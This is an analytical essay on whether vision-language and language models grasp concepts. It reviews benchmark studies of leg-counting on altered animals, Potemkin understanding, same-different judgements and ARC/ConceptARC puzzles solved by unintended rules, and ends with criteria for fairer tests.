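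A classifier may need to ignore a feature for one decision and use it for another. The turtle's colouring is incidental when the choice is between a turtle and a rifle, but ImageNet has five labels for turtles, and the markings on a shell help to tell a box turtle from a mud turtle. A network that learned to ignore colour completely would be harder to fool with paint, but it would probably be worse at naming turtles.

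No method could therefore identify the incidental features from pictures alone and be right for every purpose, even if some features do correspond to natural divisions in the world. But once people have settled that "cow" refers to a kind of animal, a cow on a beach is in fact still a cow, and a classifier that labels it "not a cow" is wrong.

This gives the defenders of concepts a better argument than the printed turtle does. Someone who knows that cows are animals and that animals walk about can work out that a cow might turn up on a beach, without having seen one there. They can also predict which changes don't affect what kind of thing it is, whereas the remedies above need someone to list those changes or data that already include them. But Lake and colleagues would still have to show that people use this knowledge to recognise the cow, rather than just its shape.

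## Tests of understanding for systems that see and answer questions

Inception v3 can label a picture of a turtle but can't answer questions about turtles. A vision-language model can answer that a turtle is a reptile with a shell and four legs, that it hatches from an egg and that painting it doesn't turn it into something else. Such a model appears to meet several of the conditions for having a concept that a plain classifier fails. But it could have learned these sentences from text and still process pictures much as a classifier does. Researchers can check whether its answers about a category agree with how it treats a picture of a member of that category.

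### An extra leg

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five models on pictures of animals with one extra leg. They had an image generator draw well-known animals from the side and then add a leg to each. After discarding unclear pictures, they had 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They showed each model every picture at three sizes and used two neutral wordings, one of which was "How many legs does this animal have?"

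The five models together gave the right number in 2.12% of cases. GPT-4.1 scored 9.5%, and the other four, including the reasoning models o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each scored below 1%.

As a control, Vo and colleagues asked the same models about 66 unaltered pictures of animals, logos, flags and other subjects, and they answered every question correctly. The models could therefore recognise the subjects and supply the usual numbers. This doesn't show that they counted, since anyone who knows that dogs have four legs can answer without looking at the picture.

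The vision components probably did register the extra legs. A probe trained on their activity gave the right number of legs 95% of the time, but the researchers could only probe models with public weights, which excluded the five in the main test.

The full test also includes altered logos (such as an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe), flags, chessboards and other images. Overall, the models were right 17% of the time and gave the familiar answer 76% of the time. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds, accuracy rose to 38% and familiar answers fell to 35%. Correct answers replaced about half of the lost familiar answers, and other mistakes replaced the rest. So recognising the subject seems to prompt a memorised number, but some errors are ordinary miscounts.

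These models made the opposite error to Inception v3, which changed its answer when only the paint had changed. They gave the same answer when the number of legs had changed, because their knowledge of dogs kept their answers steady. People who think recognition depends on concepts say that knowledge of kinds keeps human judgement steady, but such knowledge helps only if a system can also tell when a picture contradicts it.

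The 2% figure is out of date because newer models have replaced the five that Vo and colleagues tested. The team also reports similar failures for GPT-5 and Grok-4, but those models date from 2025 too. The best later evidence comes from *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026), a similar test made of 554 pairs of pictures. Each pair has an ordinary version and one in which the number of some part is unusual, such as a rabbit with four ears. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, chose between four numbers. They were right on 91.6% of the ordinary pictures and 49.5% of the altered ones.

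When the models had to write the number themselves, they still got 46.8% of the altered pictures right, so the multiple-choice format doesn't explain why they did better than the models of 2025. But the two tests also used different pictures, so the figures don't measure how much models have improved. The type of mistake is the same. More than three quarters of the wrong answers on altered pictures gave the usual number, whereas random picks among the three wrong options would give it a third of the time. Missing parts were harder than extra ones, with the models giving the usual number for about 65% of the pictures with a part removed but only 22% to 36% of those with a part added.

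People scored 97.5% on the altered pictures, but that figure comes from majority votes among 25 people, which hide individual mistakes. If each person had been right only 70% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would still have been right about 98% of the time. On their own test, Vo and colleagues report accuracies from about 45% to 96% for people working under time limits. People still do much better than the models, but the usual comparison probably overstates the difference.

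Alzahrani and colleagues switched reasoning off for these results. When they switched it on for four of the models, accuracy on altered pictures rose by an average of 3.8 points. They did not test GPT-6 Astra, so it is unclear whether the strongest systems of autumn 2026 still make this mistake when they reason at length.

Training on the task helps mainly with legs. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) describes two small models that scored 0% on Vo's extra-leg animals. After training on simple computer drawings of birds and four-legged animals, they scored between 22% and 35%. Their gains on the logos, flags and other subjects were smaller and less consistent, so they had apparently not learned to check pictures in general.

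### Defining a concept and applying it

Teachers often accept a good definition as evidence that a student understands a concept. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this inference is safe for people, who misunderstand concepts in only a few ways, but not for machines. Someone who misunderstands haiku might think the middle line has eight syllables instead of seven, and one question would reveal the mistake.

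To make this exact, they treat an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that marks each possible example $x$ as valid or invalid. Let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation and $F_h$ the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone is a smallest possible set of questions $S$ for which

$$f \in F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*.$$

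A person who answers every question in the keystone correctly must therefore understand the concept. But a machine's interpretation may lie outside $F_h$, so it could define a haiku perfectly and still accept poems that no person who gave that definition would accept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports tests of seven language models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, all in text. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, a model had to say whether examples fitted the concept, write new examples and edit existing ones. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an alternating rhyme scheme correctly, then produced words that didn't rhyme, though it recognised that they didn't when asked.

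The reported "Potemkin rates" were 0.55 for judging examples and 0.40 for both writing and editing. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that these rates make the models look worse than they were. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for the yes-or-no judging questions so that pure guessing would score 1, so a rate of 0.55 means the models answered wrongly about 28% of the time. The post is right about the judging rate, but it also halves the other two. The paper mentions scaling only for the judging task, so the 40% error rates for writing and editing appear to need no correction.

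The post's other, more serious objection is that nobody measured how people do on the same tasks. Plenty of students can recite the rules of a sonnet without being able to write one. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that, in their view, nobody who understood the concept would make. They also tried a stricter keystone, which required a correct definition and correct answers to several questions about examples, and found that passing it predicted later success only slightly better than a correct definition alone. This supports their claim that a few good answers are weak evidence that a model understands a concept, but it doesn't show that the same answers are strong evidence that a person does.

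Another of their measures partly avoids this problem by checking whether a model's answers are consistent. The model writes an example of a concept and then, in a separate session, judges whether the example fits the concept. Without the doubling, GPT-4o's answers conflicted about 32% of the time and those of the reasoning model o3-mini about 1.5%.

On a harder version, in which models wrote new questions, answered them and marked the answers, o3-mini failed about a third of the time. This version defines failure broadly. In one of the paper's examples, Claude asked how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered "third cousins" but did not accept that answer when marking it. The method counts this as a failure of understanding, though it could equally be a slip in working through the family tree.

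### Same or different

Definitions and leg counts both concern things described in the models' training text. Tests of abstract rules are meant to avoid this by using shapes with no familiar meaning.

The simplest test asks whether two shapes are the same. The answer doesn't depend on any particular shape or colour, so a system can't answer by learning what "same" looks like. Nautilus' *Same or Different?* (2021) describes how convolutional networks did on this task. In 2018, Matthew Ricci, Junkyung Kim and Thomas Serre trained networks on pairs of irregular outlines, and the networks judged new pairs correctly up to 75% of the time. Accuracy fell sharply when the shapes were larger or further apart. Two years later, Christina Funke and Judy Borowski raised accuracy above 90% with a 50-layer network, but didn't test it on other kinds of drawing.

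In 2021, Guillermo Puebla and Jeffrey Bowers tested whether four networks had learned to tell same from different. Changing the shapes' outlines from one pixel thick to two often reduced a network's accuracy from near perfect to barely above chance. Puebla concluded that such networks were very unlikely to learn the same-different relation by themselves. Funke agreed that these networks hadn't learned it, but warned against concluding that no convolutional network could. Ducklings and bees can tell same from different, so the task doesn't require language or much general knowledge.

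Bongard problems, which the Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard devised in the 1960s, use a wider range of concepts. Each has six drawings on the left that share a property and six on the right that lack it, and the solver has to name the difference. For example, the shapes on the left may be large and those on the right small, or a dot may lie inside a curve on one side and outside it on the other. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports that several studies found that vision-language models do poorly on these problems, mainly because they have trouble seeing the drawings rather than reasoning about them.

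### A small puzzle with two solutions

The best-known tests of abstract rules come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet wanted the puzzles to need only the basic knowledge that Spelke attributes to infants, such as a grasp of objects, number and simple geometry. ConceptARC is an easier collection that groups similar puzzles under 16 concepts, including "inside and outside" and "same and different".

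People see the grids as pictures, but models usually get them as numbers, with an arbitrary code from 0 to 9 for each colour. In the following puzzle, each row of three cells turns into a single cell, and the first three rows are demonstrations.

| Row | Colour codes | Middle cell | Middle code, after sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, red, green | 1, 2, 3 | Red | Red |
| Yellow, green, blue | 4, 3, 1 | Green | Green |
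| Blue, yellow, grey | 1, 4, 5 | Yellow | Yellow |
| Yellow, blue, red (test) | 4, 1, 2 | Blue | Red |

Someone looking at the colours will probably choose the middle cell, which is blue in the test row. A program that receives the codes could instead sort them and pick the middle number. This rule also fits every demonstration, but it gives red for the test row.

If the test row had been blue, red, yellow, both rules would have given red, and a correct answer wouldn't have shown which one the program had used. With three different colours in random order, the rules agree a third of the time, so a program using the wrong rule would pass ten consecutive tests only about once in 59,000 attempts.

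### Right answers from unintended rules

In *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, Mitchell (2023) reported that GPT-4 did much worse than people on ConceptARC, a set of such puzzles. By 2025 the gap in accuracy had closed for at least one model. Beger, Mitchell and colleagues gave 480 ConceptARC tasks to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 as grids of numbers. The best score was o3's 77.1%, compared with 73.0% for people.

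The researchers also asked the models to state the rule they had found, and compared it with the rule the designers intended. In one task, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the colour codes that appeared least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This rule fitted the demonstrations and happened to give the right answer. On another task, Gemini used colour codes to decide which shapes to remove, and its rule failed on the test grid.

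About 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was unintended or wrong. The figure was about the same for Gemini, 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The human figure is uncertain because the researchers couldn't classify the rules for another 19% of people's correct answers. If all of those rules were unintended or wrong, the human figure would be 26%, close to o3's. That is unlikely, but the true difference between o3 and people could well be smaller than 20 points.

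A model may also state a rule that it didn't use to reach its answer. Beger and colleagues checked a sample and found that the answer followed from the stated rule in over 90% of cases. This makes the rules reasonable evidence, but it doesn't show what the model computed.

When the models got the puzzles as pictures, accuracy dropped to between 4% and 6%. o3's accuracy rose to 29.2% when it could write and run programs to analyse the pictures. In that setting, it stated the intended rule for 40% of the tasks, so it sometimes found the rule but couldn't produce the right grid. Accuracy can therefore understate a model's grasp of a rule as well as overstate it.

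### The case for taking the scores at face value

Models have improved a lot since then. The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the ARC tests, lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the original puzzles, as of July 2026. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small interactive environments where the solver must discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of them, but the best model scored about 0.5% when the test was released. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard set-up.

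Such scores are worth taking seriously, partly because the foundation keeps many of its test puzzles private, so models can't simply recall the answers. An unintended rule that solves an unseen puzzle has also generalised at least that far, and Beger and colleagues don't call such rules incorrect. In the setting where they checked its rules, o3 gave both the correct answer and the intended rule on about 55% of the ConceptARC tasks. People did so on between 54% and 68%, depending on how one treats the unclassified rules. High ARC scores should also count as evidence of understanding for anyone who took low scores as evidence against it.

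The models' internal activity also provides some support. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, recorded a model's activity after it had read a puzzle's demonstrations. They checked how often two puzzles that used the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, produced more similar activity than two that used different operations. The chance level is 50%. In Qwen3.5-27B, the figure reached 73.4%, and it was still 71.6% when they compared only puzzles that looked alike. This suggests that the model represents the operation as well as the look of the grids, although they haven't shown that it uses this representation to find its answers.

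The main reason for doubt is that success on one version of the test has poorly predicted success on the next. An early version of o3 scored as high as 88% on the original ARC in 2024, but no model reached 1% when ARC-AGI-3 appeared more than a year later. The new format requires exploration, so a solver could understand the old puzzles and still fail the new ones. Still, the low scores show that ARC measured a narrower skill than the general ability many people thought it measured.

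Mondorf and colleagues found a similar weakness within single puzzles. They generated 1,600 new ConceptARC-style tasks with a program they wrote and gave models ten test grids for each. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the openly available models they tested, solved 63.5% of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the tasks, but all ten in only 23%. Occasional slips could explain some of these failures, since a single wrong cell counts as an error, but not all of them. A model that always found the right rule but slipped on one grid in twenty would still complete about 60% of the tasks. The models were also much worse at judging same and different, where the best score was 44%, than at finding the centre of something, where it was 83%.

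### What a good test needs

A good test needs cases that the model can't have seen before. ConceptARC has been public since 2023, and the models that Mondorf and colleagues tested averaged 54% on the original tasks but 31% on new ones. The models may have seen the old answers in training, or the new tasks may be harder. Giving both sets to people would help show whether the new tasks are harder. For pictures, new cases could include invented animals. If a model counts an invented animal's legs correctly but miscounts the legs of a five-legged dog, its mistake probably comes from what it has learned about dogs rather than an inability to count legs.

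The test cases must also distinguish a model that uses the intended rule from one that uses a likely shortcut, as the last row of the colour puzzle does. If every animal in a test had an extra leg, a model could answer correctly by recalling the usual number of legs and adding one. Including ordinary animals and animals with a missing leg would prevent this.

People should take the test under the same conditions as the models. Beger and colleagues compared models that received numbers with people who saw pictures, and they acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people given the numbers would use the same shortcuts. Conditions can matter just as much when comparing two runs of one model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 and, on the same day, 99.9% in another set-up that included OpenAI's own tools for managing what information is available to the model. Whether those tools are a fair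 aid, like giving a person a notepad, depends on what the test is meant to measure.

Finally, researchers should agree beforehand on what a failure would mean. A wrong answer to a picture puzzle could come from not seeing the grid, not finding the rule or not applying it correctly, and researchers can tell these apart by asking about each step. A test for the turtle dispute could describe an invented animal in a few sentences, including which features matter and which vary, and then show it repainted, with parts missing and next to lookalikes. People and models would get the same sentences, pictures and time. Before the test, those who doubt that models understand should say whether a model that did as well as people would change their minds, and those who credit models with understanding should say what result would count against their view.
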